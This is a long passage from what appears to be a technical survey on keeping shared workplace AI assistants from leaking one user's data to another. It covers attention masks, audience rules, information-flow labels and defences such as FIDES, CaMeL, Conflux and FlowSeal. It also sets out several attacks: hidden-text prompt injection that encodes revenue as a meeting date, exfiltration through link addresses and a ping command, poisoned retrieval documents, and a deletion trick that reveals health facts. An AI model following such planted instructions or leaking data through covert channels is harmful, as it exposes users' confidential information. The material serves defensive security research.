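A more practical problem is the prompt cache, where servers store the keys and values of processed text to save time on later requests. In the three-span example, suppose the server first processes F and E for the finance lead without a mask. The stored keys and values for E then carry part of the figure. If the server reuses them for the engineer and only then stops R from reading F, the figure can still reach the reply through E. Russinovich warns that applying a different mask for each user to the same stored text voids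 the guarantee, and advises computing each cache under the visibility rules that will apply when the server reuses it.

The subset rule avoids this problem because what E may read depends on E's own label, not on who is asking. E never reads F, even when the finance lead makes the request, so E's stored results are safe for everyone in the channel. But the cache must still separate results computed under different rules. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports shared caches that looked up entries by their tokens and a few facts about the model, and so mixed up requests that should have stayed separate. Such a cache could confuse masked and unmasked results for the same text.

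### Text the model cannot use

As with ring 3, the assistant can't summarise the contractor's document if it is hidden. If the assistant reads the document, the guarantee no longer covers the summary. Russinovich recommends masking only when the model should not use the text at all.

A theoretical result points to the same trade-off. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) argues that an ordinary transformer cannot guarantee that its decisions about tools and permissions depend only on the meaning of untrusted text, not on how an attacker encodes it. The argument assumes that the positions behind the decision give that text some positive attention weight. Hard masks can remove this weight, so the result does not apply to them. But the paper also notes that banning all influence from untrusted input would rule out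 ordinary question answering.

An application could try to get both by generating the summary and the decision to send mail separately, with different masks. The mask for the summary would allow attention to the contractor's document, but the mask for the mail decision would not. However, if the finance lead asked the assistant to email the summary to a client, the positions that generate the email would need to attend to text the contractor had influenced, and the mask would block them.

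The assistant's own output needs visibility labels as well as provenance labels. If a private reply to the finance lead contains the margin, "22", those tokens occupy new positions outside F. Unless the software restricts them to the finance lead too, the model can attend to them when it next replies to the engineer. A cautious rule makes each generated token visible only to people who may see everything the model read to produce it. Over a long conversation, this rule can restrict a harmless sentence to one person because the model could attend to the ledger when it generated the sentence.

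Masks can also make a model less capable even when the reply can attend to all of the text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation*, divided long inputs into blocks that could not attend to one another, except for the final block, which could attend to them all. Qwen3 8B's average score on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, fell from 37.9 to 18.3 with the best way of dividing the text. Its score on summarization fell only from 24.0 to 22.8, but its score on questions about several documents fell from 40.5 to 17.9. Training models to imitate their own answers under full attention recovered most of the loss.

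In the project channel, the engineer's message might refer to "the second option" in an earlier message that its tokens cannot attend to. The model could still resolve the reference when generating the reply if the reply's tokens could attend to both messages, but a model trained with full attention has had little training in this.

A mask between documents can still make some attacks less effective. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) tested models that answer questions from retrieved documents, some of which an attacker had written to support a false answer. The mask stopped the documents from attending to one another, so the false ones could not alter the vectors of the honest ones, but the answer could still attend to them all. With one false document among five, the mask cut the rate at which a Llama model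 gave the attacker's answer from 41 to 17 per cent on one test set. With three among ten, on a harder set, the rate fell only from 82 to 67 per cent.

This mask lowered accuracy on inputs that contained no attack until the researchers briefly retrained the model. Applying the mask requires control over the attention calculation, so they could test only open models. A company that uses a closed model through an API would need the provider to supply the mask.

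### Masks for individual users

None of the published systems discussed here has been tested with a separate hard mask for each person in one shared conversation. Russinovich suggests a similar design for law and finance firms, in which a single assistant would work on several clients' matters with a mask between them, but does not evaluate it.

The closest tested system, *Bio-MemArt* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2026), controls access to stored memory. It is designed for an assistant, such as one on a shared home device, that keeps the keys and values from several people's past conversations in one pool. Each stored block carries a numerical template of its owner's face or palm print. When someone asks a question, the software compares that person's face or palm print with the templates and excludes every block that does not match before the model searches the rest. The attention layers are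 unchanged, but a block kept out of the window has no more influence than one with zero attention weight.

In tests with up to five people per pool, the software recognised the owner by face 95.7 per cent of the time and wrongly accepted another person 0.9 per cent of the time. For palm prints the rates were 97.6 and 2.0 per cent. If the software accepts the wrong person, removing the other blocks offers no protection, because that person's questions then draw on the owner's memory. A workplace assistant could avoid face-matching errors by using login records instead. But each block in this design has a single owner, so the engineer's message, which three people may read, would need a list of readers instead of a template.

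## Audience rules that decide what may enter the context

Keeping a private passage out of the window is simpler than masking it, because a mask has to hide the passage at every layer and along every chain of attention. Many workplace assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, so they can exclude passages at the retrieval step. Before the model runs, a program searches the company's files and messages for passages related to the request and adds the closest matches to the window. That program can check whether the person asking may read each passage, but that check is not enough when other people will see the reply.

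The Microsoft paper *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter check. A document *d* may enter the window only if *P* ⊆ *R*(*d*), where *P* is the audience, meaning everyone who will be able to read the output, and *R*(*d*) is the set of people who may read *d*. For an email to Bob with a copy to Charlie, the audience is Bob, Charlie and the sender. If the assistant is editing a shared document, the audience is everyone who can open that document. When a document fails the check, the software must get the user's explicit consent to include it, or leave it out if nobody will review the output before it goes out.

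In the project channel, only the finance lead may read the ledger, but all three people will read the summary of the contractor's document. The ledger therefore stays out of the context window, and the assistant cannot hint at a discount because the margin was never in its context. When the finance lead asks about the margin privately, she is the only reader, so the ledger may enter the context.

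The rule gives a strong guarantee if the model holds no company secrets. Every reader may open everything retrieved for the reply, so any of them could give the same passages to the same model and get a similar answer, even if an attacker hides instructions in the text. But the search program must apply the check before it ranks the results. If it picks the ten closest passages and then removes three that fail, a reader who sees only seven sources can infer that restricted material matched the question.

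### A date that reveals a revenue figure

Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example in which Alice's assistant drafts replies to her email, and Bob can send her messages but cannot read her mailbox. Bob emails Alice and asks her to suggest a day for a meeting. He also includes an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose the day of the month that matches that number.

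Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply. The retrieval program searches her mailbox using both her request and Bob's email, and finds a message that gives the revenue as 7 million dollars. The assistant drafts a friendly reply proposing 7th May. Alice sees nothing wrong with the date and sends the reply, and Bob learns the revenue from the date. The paper presents this as a worked example and does not measure how often the attack succeeds.

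Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one is called steganography. For example, a proposed day of the month can encode any of 31 values. Two proposed dates, each from anywhere in the year, allow about 133,000 combinations, enough to encode any five-digit number.

Input and output filters both struggle to catch this attack. An input filter checks for instructions that do not belong in an email, but Alice's manager might send a genuine request for the same figure. The two requests differ in who sent them, as with the two identical windows discussed earlier. An output filter checks the draft for sensitive content, and "7th May" contains none. Even if the filter detected the number, it would need information about whether Bob may see it. Alice's review fails because she sees the draft but not the search that produced it.

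CaMeL, an agent design from 2025, plans the steps of a task from the user's request alone, and text the assistant reads later cannot change the sequence. Bhatt and colleagues say Bob's attack would still succeed. It needs no extra step, because answering Bob already involves reading his email, searching the mailbox and writing to him. He only changes what the assistant searches for and which date the draft proposes.

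CaMeL also enforces policies on data, and the paper says that steganography can defeat these too. That claim is convincing for a policy that inspects the draft's wording. A policy that tracked which documents went into the draft could still block sending it to Bob, but that would be much the same restriction as the audience rule.

The audience rule keeps the revenue message out of the context because Bob isn't allowed to read it. His hidden instruction may still reach the model and spoil the reply, but the assistant has no revenue figure to encode. The rule protects confidentiality, but integrity requires other controls, such as limiting actions to those that all the principals are permitted to take.

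Audience rules protect only against readers the software counts as part of the audience. In the Slack AI attack of 2024, the user was the only reader of the answer and was allowed to see both the API key and the attacker's public message. The key leaked through the address of a link. To prevent that, the software would have to count the server behind a link as part of the audience, or block such links.

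If the software asks for Alice's consent but shows her only the draft, she repeats the review that already failed. She needs to see that the draft uses a message about Project X's revenue and that Bob isn't allowed to read that message. The paper also treats the information as Alice's to release. In a company, an employee who is allowed to read a file often has no right to share it, so the software should sometimes ask the file's owner for consent instead.

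### Models trained on restricted documents

Keeping a document out of the context window does not stop the model from revealing contents it learned in training. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used Dungeons & Dragons spells as documents and character classes as job roles. A fixed filter compared each user's role with the labels on each spell. In some of the failures, the filter withheld the spell, but the model answered from its own knowledge of the game.

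The experiment also tested four language models as the filter. The best one made the right decision on 85 per cent of 389 queries, compared with 91 per cent for the fixed filter, which means about 58 wrong decisions instead of 35. A model can interpret roles described in ordinary language, which the fixed filter cannot, but the extra errors are a serious drawback for access control.

Companies face the same problem when they fine-tune a model (train it further) on their own documents, because the model may later repeat or paraphrase those documents to anyone who uses it. Bhatt and colleagues therefore extend the audience rule to let a user use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every private document used to train it.

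They consider weaker protections, including removing names and other personal details from the training data. The most formal is differential privacy, which adds randomness to training. It guarantees that removing one document changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup>, where a smaller ε means more privacy. But a business secret may appear in many documents, and for *k* related documents the limit rises to *e*<sup>*k*ε</sup>. With ε = 1 and ten documents, the limit is about 22,000, which is almost no protection. A much smaller ε would restore the protection but make the model far less useful.

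The strict rule forces a choice about what to train on. A company that used all its private files might produce a model that nobody was allowed to use. If an administrator already knows who needs the model, software can simply scan the files and keep those that all these people may read. Otherwise it has to choose the people and the documents together. Here is a small example:

| Document | Finance lead | Project manager | Engineer | Contractor |
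| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Style guide | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Project plan | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Build manual | no | yes | yes | no |
| Test reports | no | yes | yes | no |
| Ledger | yes | no | no | no |

Access permissions can be drawn as a graph, with a line from each document to each person who may read it. A biclique is a group of documents and a group of people in which every person may read every document. Any biclique is a safe choice under the rule, and one measure of its size is the number of lines it contains.

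| People | Documents they may all read | Lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four | Style guide | 4 |
| Finance lead, project manager, engineer | Style guide, project plan | 6 |
| Project manager, engineer | All except the ledger | 8 |
| Finance lead | Style guide, project plan, ledger | 3 |

The largest biclique here gives two people a model trained on four documents. Finding the largest one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut in which their program takes each distinct access list in turn, collects every document that all the people on that list may read, discards results with too few people or documents, and keeps the one with the most lines.

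The shortcut finds the best answer in this example because some documents have exactly the project manager and the engineer on their list. It can miss the best answer when no document's list matches the best group exactly. Suppose one document is open to Ann, Ben and Cat, and another to Ann, Ben and Dan. The program finds only bicliques of three lines, although Ann and Ben share both documents and so form a biclique of four. The researchers expect this to be uncommon in companies, where a few groups typically control access to very many files.

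Microsoft offers a first version of this method in Copilot Tuning, which trains models on a company's documents. The number of lines is only a rough guide to usefulness, since eight people with one handbook score the same as two people with four technical manuals. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that later versions give more weight to important users or documents.

In a group conversation, the assistant may use only a model that everyone present is cleared for. If no such model exists, for example because an outsider is taking part, the assistant must use a general model that was not trained on private data.

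### What a whole group may read

The audience rule becomes more restrictive as groups grow. If each of *n* people may read a share *p* of the files, and their permissions are independent, the share that all of them may read is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. For five people who may each read 60 per cent, that is 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 8 per cent.

In practice, people's permissions are correlated, because companies usually grant access to teams or to the whole staff. Suppose half the files are open to everyone and each person may read a random fifth of the rest. Each person can then read 60 per cent of the files, and the share that everyone in a group can read never falls below 50 per cent, however large the group.

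| People in the conversation | Independent permissions | Half the files open to all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 52% |
| 3 | 22% | 50% |
| 5 | 8% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 50% |

Five people who can each read 60 per cent of the files might have anywhere from none to 60 per cent of the files in common. The 8 per cent figure is therefore too low for a team whose members got their access through the same groups. It may be too high for a mixed group, because a contractor who belongs to none of the staff groups can reduce the shared files to almost nothing, however much the others have in common.

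The average also doesn't show which files are missing. Even if a channel can use half the company's documents, its main question may go unanswered if the answer is in the ledger. One remedy is to use two separate context windows, one for a general reply to the channel and one for a private reply to the finance lead.

### When the audience changes or the list is wrong

Suppose the finance lead and the engineer are talking without the contractor, and the assistant quotes a cost report that both may read. A week later the contractor joins and scrolls back. The access check was correct when the assistant wrote the reply, but the audience has grown. The application could hide earlier messages from newcomers, but it would also have to rebuild the context window, because the cost report may still be in the conversation history and could influence the next reply.

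According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), when a user added someone to an existing chat, ChatGPT copied the conversation into a new group chat. Any member could then pass the invitation link to others, so a message written for two readers might reach twenty.

Forwarding is harder to control because the audience rule, like an access control list, cannot stop a reader from copying text out of the product. But software can check sharing inside the product. Microsoft's *Session and Response Sharing in M365 Copilot* (2026), a roadmap entry for a feature still in development in July, describes links that open a chat or a single response and let the recipient continue from it. To apply the audience rule there, the software would have to record the sources behind each response and check that everyone who opens the link has permission to see them.

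The rule also depends on correct access lists, and Bhatt and colleagues leave lists that change or contain mistakes to future work. If someone once shared a salary folder with the whole company, the rule will let any employee's assistant use it. Such mistakes matter more with an assistant, because employees can find what is in the folder without knowing that it exists. Changes to a list are especially awkward for a fine-tuned model, because when a user loses access to one training document, the company has to withdraw the model from that user or retrain it without the document.

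Some facts have no list of permitted readers because someone typed them into a conversation. A sensible default is to share them only with people who could see the message at the time. If the finance lead mentions the margin in a private chat and the engineer later asks about it in the channel, this default correctly withholds it. It works less well if the finance lead writes, "Our margin is 22 per cent, so draft a post offering the contractor a discount." A strict check would exclude her own request because the contractor isn't allowed to read it. In the paper's email example, the check applies to what the assistant retrieves, not to what Alice types.

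The default can also hide too much. Daniel, a fictional employee in MuPPET, had told four colleagues about his health condition. The assistant could not use that conversation when replying to his whole team, so it could not account for his limited capacity at weekends unless someone had recorded that separately.

The audience rule does not stop readers from combining permitted facts. If the engineer may see the contract price and the cost, the rule lets the assistant work out the margin for her, since she could do so herself. The rule therefore limits readers to what they could work out from documents they may open, which is a weaker guarantee than the paper's claim that no one learns anything they are not authorised to know. The difference matters more with an assistant, because it can combine hundreds of files that no employee would have time to read together.

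### Group conversations in current products

Products differ in whose permissions they use for a group, and few apply the full audience rule. The table is based on documentation from Microsoft, Slack, Glean (a workplace search company), Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Tag is Anthropic's assistant for Slack channels.

| Product | What the assistant may search | Protection for other readers' limits | Memory |
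| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot in Teams group chats | What the person asking may read | The asker approves replies based on restricted sources | No stated rule for group chats |
| Slackbot | What the person asking may read | No stated rule for the rest of a channel | Users can build up a memory; no stated rule for channels |
| Glean's Public Mode | Content shared broadly across the company | The narrower search itself | No stated rule |
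| Claude Tag | What an administrator has connected to the channel | The administrator's choice of connections | Kept by channel, not by person |
| ChatGPT group chats | The chat, uploaded files and search results | No separate check described | Personal memory not used |

Copilot comes close to the consent version of the audience rule. According to Microsoft, it posts a reply immediately if the reply uses the web or if everyone in the chat has access to the sources. Otherwise, only the person who asked sees the reply at first, and they can approve or reject it. This feature was in public preview when Microsoft published the guide.

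The guide describes a preview of the reply but mentions no list of the restricted sources behind it, so the asker could miss an encoded figure like "7th May". If the asker rejects the reply, everyone receives a message that Copilot could not share a response. Since the preview appears only when some members lack access to a source, that message reveals that restricted material was relevant to the question. Existing permissions control each participant's access to the files, as Microsoft said when it announced the feature, but an approved reply can pass on the files' contents to members who lack access.

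Slack promises that Slackbot will show only what "you", the person asking, can access. But Slack also encourages users to tag Slackbot into a channel and share its answer with everyone there, and the promise does not cover those other readers.

Glean applies a simpler version of the audience rule. In Public Mode, it answers a channel using only broadly shared material, such as company-wide wiki pages and public Slack channels. New colleagues can join safely because they could already read these sources, though an outside guest might not have access. For Glean's agents, *Enable Public Mode* lets administrators base public replies on the requesting user's permissions instead, which brings back the audience problem.

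In a channel, Claude Tag normally uses service accounts that Anthropic gives it rather than the asker's permissions. Everyone in the channel can use whatever an administrator has connected there. If the administrator connected the ledger to the project channel, the contractor could get the margin by asking for it. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that replies can expose data to people who couldn't see it in the source system. It advises companies to send sensitive replies only to the requester or to check the audience's access before posting.

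The administrator can follow the audience rule manually by connecting only sources that every member may read. Intermediate results matter too, because leaving a figure out of the reply does not hide it. Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* explains that anyone in the channel can open a full record of a session, including every tool call. A running thread also keeps the connections it started with, even if an administrator changes the channel's settings. This behavior does not meet Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of checking rights on every access.

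Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates* states that Claude is off by default in any channel that includes a guest. In channels shared with another company, Claude answers only if an administrator has turned it on, and then with limited access.

Claude Tag can also use a person's own connected tools, such as a calendar or email account, for a task that person requests and approves. Anthropic says requests from other people in the thread still run with the channel's access. According to Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels*, Claude may ask the tools' owner to review a result before posting it.

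The products also handle memory differently. OpenAI kept personal memory out of ChatGPT group chats and created no new memories from them, so memory could not expose facts from someone's private chats to the group. OpenAI is now retiring group chats. According to *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, users have been unable to create or join them since 9 July 2026, though some can still post in existing ones.

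Claude Tag remembers through notes that Anthropic keeps separately for each channel. In a public channel, Claude can also save notes that it reads in every channel of the workspace. If that channel later becomes private, those notes stay shared until someone deletes them, so stored memory needs its own audience limits.

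## Influence rules that decide what the assistant may do

The audience rule controls which documents may enter the window, but not how their text affects the assistant's actions. The contractor's document passes the check because everyone in the project channel may read it, and its text can then influence an email the assistant sends or a change it makes to a record. To prevent that, software outside the model has to track whose text could have affected each action. Those people are the action's influence set, and an influence rule checks their permissions before the assistant acts.

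### Labels that follow data

Information-flow control tracks data after a program has permission to read it. Each piece of data has a label, and when a program combines two pieces, the result gets a label at least as restrictive as either. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in 1976. Her labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a least upper bound, or join, written ⊔. Anything derived from *x* and *y* carries the label ℓ<sub>x</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>y</sub>.

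*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels made of sets of people. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, and an integrity label lists those who may have written it. When data from two sources is combined, the join of the confidentiality labels keeps only the people on both lists, and the join of the integrity labels keeps everyone on either list. Suppose the finance lead wrote the ledger, which only she may read, and the contractor wrote a document that all three people may read. Only the finance lead may read a text based on both, and its integrity label lists her and the contractor as possible writers.

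Earlier systems used labels to limit what a program could do. Under the low-water-mark rule that Biba described in 1977, a program's integrity level drops when it reads less trustworthy data. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt recount that a later system, LOMAC, brought this rule to ordinary operating systems, where security conflicted with usefulness because programs lost privileges as they read less trustworthy data. Biba's levels also form a single ranking, which cannot express the channel's permissions table.

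Myers and Liskov's decentralised labels, published in 2000, suit several parties better. Each owner of a piece of data attaches a list of permitted readers, and the data may go only to people on every owner's list. An owner can relax their own list but nobody else's. Operating systems then applied labels to services with many users. HiStar enforced them in a small kernel. Asbestos also enforced them in its kernel and let a single server keep its work for each user in a separate "event process", so that a bug in the server need not expose one user's data to another.

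### FIDES

Any text in a transformer's context window can influence its output, so the cautious rule is to give each output the join of all the labels in the window. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the result "label explosion", in which every piece of text eventually carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another.

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES, a planner for assistants. Its software labels each tool result, keeps a running label for the conversation, and checks each proposed tool call against a policy. One policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced it. Another allows the assistant to send data only to recipients who are all allowed to read it. An organisation can require both. If it requires only the first, the assistant can send restricted data to people not allowed to read it, but only when no untrusted text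 could have prompted the release. Costa and colleagues describe this as a form of robust declassification.

With these policies alone, one outside email in the window would block every later action. FIDES therefore stores any tool result that would make the conversation's label more restrictive in a variable, and shows the model only the variable's name, such as "#read_emails_0". The model can pass that name to another tool without seeing the contents. If the task requires a summary, a second, quarantined model with no tools reads the text and puts the summary in another variable.

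Influence rules solve a problem that attention masks could not. If the finance lead asks the assistant to email a summary of the contractor's document to a client, her request alone determines whether the email is sent and to whom. The contractor's text affects only the body of the message, so he could still make the summary misleading but could not redirect the email.

Some tasks require the planner to use information from the document. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed format and record that format in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a day of the month about five, so a policy might accept these from an untrusted document but reject free text. However, the number of bits does not measure the possible harm. An eight-digit account number carries only about 27 bits, but an attacker who supplies it could redirect a payment.

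FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than non-interference. It controls where data goes, but an observer may still learn something about secret data from which tools the assistant calls. For example, if the assistant starts a build only when a secret margin exceeds 20 per cent, anyone who sees the build and knows the rule learns that the margin is above that level. Costa and colleagues judged full non-interference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the assistant had read a secret.

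The paper's threat model also treats the user's messages as trusted. In the project channel, a policy with only "trusted" and "untrusted" labels would mark both the engineer and the finance lead as trusted, so the engineer could have the assistant send mail outside the company. Labels that list the set of writers could distinguish the two, but the paper's example policies do not use them.

### CaMeL

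CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses two models to keep untrusted text from changing its plan. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads outside text and extracts values for the program, but cannot change the program.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains how CaMeL also protects the data. CaMeL's interpreter attaches "capabilities" to each value that record where it came from and who may read it. Unlike the unforgeable tickets that Hardy recommended, these capabilities describe data and do not by themselves grant permission. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tool, its arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny".

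The two designs differ most when the right action depends on what a document contains. If a user asks the assistant to complete today's tasks in a to-do app, the assistant must read the list before it can choose its tools. FIDES can open the variable that holds the list and accept tighter restrictions afterwards. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on tool results in this way.

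### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which some emails, files and web pages contain hidden instructions. In the 2025 tests, FIDES stopped every attack when its policy checks were on. Some attacks succeeded when the checks were off, so hiding text alone was not enough. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more with o1.

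Rules of this kind had reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed by up to 30 per cent. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison was unfair, because the protected agents worked without human help while the unprotected ones would in practice have needed a person to approve their consequential actions. They therefore counted approvals. They also built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies and can plan around them. These are their results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

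| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals across completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No labels, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels, nothing hidden | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

With labels, the assistant interrupted people much less often, but even PRUDENTIA failed or needed help with about four in ten tasks. No attacks succeeded in these tests, partly because the researchers assumed that a person would notice and refuse any harmful action. The results therefore measure how often the assistant needs a person, not how well people decide which actions to allow.

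*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than spotlighting and two other defences, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL with several newer models, using both fixed attacks and attacks that the benchmark generates. Fewer than 7 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Without a defence, about half of the fixed attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

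### Everyone who influenced an action must have permission for it

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt replace the division between trusted and untrusted text with the names of the people involved. Their system, Conflux, allows an action only if every principal in its influence set may perform it. Let *P*(*u*, *a*) mean that principal *u* may perform action *a*. For an influence set *X*, the permitted actions are

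Permitted(*X*) = {*a* : *P*(*u*, *a*) for every *u* in *X*}.

The influence set contains everyone who wrote something the model has read in the current run, and anyone who supplied a part of the action that carries authority, such as the address an email is sent to. Conflux checks these names against the organisation's existing access lists, so nobody has to write a separate policy for the assistant.

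In the paper's example, Ava asks an assistant to update a customer record with a status from Ben's report. Conflux allows the update only if both Ava and Ben have permission to update customer records. If a stranger's document contains a hidden instruction, the stranger joins the influence set as the document's author. Conflux then blocks the action because he lacks permission, so it does not need to detect the prompt injection.

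In the project channel, three kinds of action have effects outside the conversation: updating records, sending mail outside the company and running builds. Conflux uses separate checks for reading the ledger and posting comments. Suppose the finance lead starts a session, and the assistant then reads the engineer's message and the contractor's document.

| Text the assistant has read | Influence set | Update records | Send mail outside | Run builds |
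| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance lead's request | Finance lead | yes | yes | no |
| Engineer's message as well | Finance lead, engineer | yes | no | no |
| Contractor's document as well | All three | no | no | no |

The assistant loses permissions here even though there is no attack or misconduct. After it reads the engineer's message, it can only update records. It cannot run the build the engineer asked for, because the finance lead's text is also in the window and she has no permission to run builds. After it reads the contractor's document, it can do none of the three actions.

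Reading more text can never restore a permission. If *X* ⊆ *Y*, then Permitted(*Y*) ⊆ Permitted(*X*), because each additional person adds a condition. The assistant's replies inherit the full influence set, so the restrictions last as long as those replies stay in the window. Taken literally, the rule also applies to the administrator who wrote the system message, who would then need permission for every action the assistant takes.

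Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call a rule sound if it allows an action only when everyone who influenced the action has permission for it. They prove that no sound rule based only on the influence set and the permissions can allow more than Conflux does. But this definition excludes actions that are normal in an office. An accountant pays an invoice because a supplier sent it, although the supplier has no right to make payments from the company's account. The payment is legitimate because the accountant judged that it should be made. Conflux does not rely on the model's judgement in this way, since an attacker might control it.

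### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem concerns privilege escalation, which occurs when someone who influenced an action has no permission for it. The theorem rules this out under five assumptions:

- Every action passes through the check, and runs only if the separate checks on reading, visibility, consent and arguments also allow it.
- The records name everyone whose input affected the action, including anyone who influenced the choice of tool or recipient. Copied text keeps its original authors.
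- The software applies the rule correctly.
- The action that runs is the one the software checked, and the software checks current permissions again at the moment of acting.
- The influence set is not empty and contains no unknown author.

The proof follows the run step by step. Each time the assistant reads something, the software adds whoever wrote it to the influence set, and it never removes anyone. The set therefore includes everyone who influenced a given action. The rule checks that each of them has permission, so nobody without permission can have influenced an action it allows. The proof does not depend on how the model behaves, so a cleverer attack on the model does not weaken it.

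An attacker would therefore look for a case where an assumption fails. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how the first assumption failed in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running the network command "ping". A hidden instruction could make the assistant read secret keys and ping an address containing them, and the address lookup would send the keys to the attacker's server.

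The theorem also does not cover confidentiality or usefulness. It applies to kinds of action, not their details, so an engineer with permission to update records could cause the finance lead's update to contain the wrong date.

The experimental evidence is limited. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt ran AgentDojo only on tasks that read data, so Conflux had no outside effects to block. As they acknowledge, these runs don't measure how well Conflux protects an assistant or how much it reduces the assistant's usefulness. In their other tests, they explored small formal models rather than a working assistant.

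### Ways to restore permissions

The simplest remedy is to change when the assistant reads each text. It can send the finance lead's email before it opens the engineer's message, and change the delivery date before it opens the contractor's document. It can also run the build in a separate session that contains only the engineer's text. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this exposure planning. Their planner searches for a sequence in which each action is permitted at the time the assistant takes it, and it penalizes each new principal. Exposure planning cannot help when a single action needs text from people with different permissions. It is also difficult in a live channel, where the contractor may post before anyone asks for an email.

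Endorsement lets an authorised person accept untrusted text for a given purpose. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks, each requiring a protected action. The user could approve the ten actions one by one, or endorse the email once and let the assistant continue. In their tests with o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals across its completed tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 per cent against 75.7).

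In a shared channel, the system also has to decide whose endorsement counts. Conflux allows endorsement to change the recorded author but does not treat it as a new permission. Suppose the finance lead endorses a paragraph by the contractor and the software records her as its author. The assistant could then use the paragraph in an outside email, because she is allowed to send outside emails. If the engineer endorsed it instead, the email would stay blocked.

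The finance lead may endorse a hidden instruction along with the paragraph. Endorsing short extracts is safer than endorsing a whole document, but it takes more requests, and people who receive many requests start to approve them without reading them. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the text's labels and origin in each request, and leave the interface design to future work.

Declassification, the counterpart for confidentiality, is harder to grant in advance. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation, so PRUDENTIA leaves declassification out and the user approves each disclosure instead. For example, the finance lead could let the assistant tell the engineer that the margin is "about a fifth" without releasing the ledger for other uses.

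Quarantined reading can also preserve permissions, but the policy has to allow some influence. If a quarantined model extracts a delivery date from the contractor's document, a FIDES policy might allow the update because a date carries little information. Under Conflux's rule, the contractor would need permission to update records if the date counts as a part of the action that carries authority, because he still chose the date. A company might reasonably let the contractor influence a delivery date but not a bank account.

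More precise labels would avoid some restrictions without making exceptions to the rules. Costa and colleagues describe how Siddiqui and colleagues look for the messages that influenced a response and regenerate it from those messages alone. The new response can carry a less restrictive label because the other messages were not in the window. But the discarded messages may have affected which ones the software kept, so some of their influence could remain.

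*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests graded labels that estimate how much each source contributed. Researchers could estimate this by removing a source and measuring how the model's choice of action changes, or by studying the model's internal workings. Graded labels would require a threshold below which software ignores a source, but an attacker may need very little influence, since adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction.

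### FlowSeal's rule for recipients

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* introduces a system that automates part of declassification. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) were concerned with people who obtain private information from someone's assistant through apparently normal requests. In one attack, a woman creates a shared page that mixes true and false statements about her former husband's health, then asks another person's assistant to delete the entries that do not match its records. The assistant deletes the false ones, and she learns the truth from the entries that remain, although the assistant never wrote anything sensitive.

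Their system, FlowSeal, intercepts every tool call that writes or shares data and sorts the recipients into three groups.

| Recipient | What FlowSeal does |
| --- | --- |
| Trusted by the owner of the data | Allows the message |
| Explicitly untrusted | Blocks the message, whatever it contains |
| Unknown | Has a separate model check the message against the protected records |

The checking model receives only the protected records and the proposed output, and returns "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". If the owner consents, an unknown recipient becomes trusted for particular records. In the project channel, the checker would have to detect that a recommended discount reveals something about the margin.

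By FlowSeal's theorem, protected information cannot reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers "SAFE". The software thus guarantees that the check takes place, but not that the answer is right. In tests with eight attacks, 0 to 3.3 per cent of the sensitive items leaked. The assistant completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best alternative. In a smaller test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack obtained 34.7 per cent of the items under PrivacyChecker and none under FlowSeal.

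These tests exclude prompt injection, although an attacker's text could appear in the proposed output that the checker reads. The formal model also has only one owner of sensitive data. A shared channel would need a separate list of trusted recipients for each owner's records, much like Myers and Liskov's labels.

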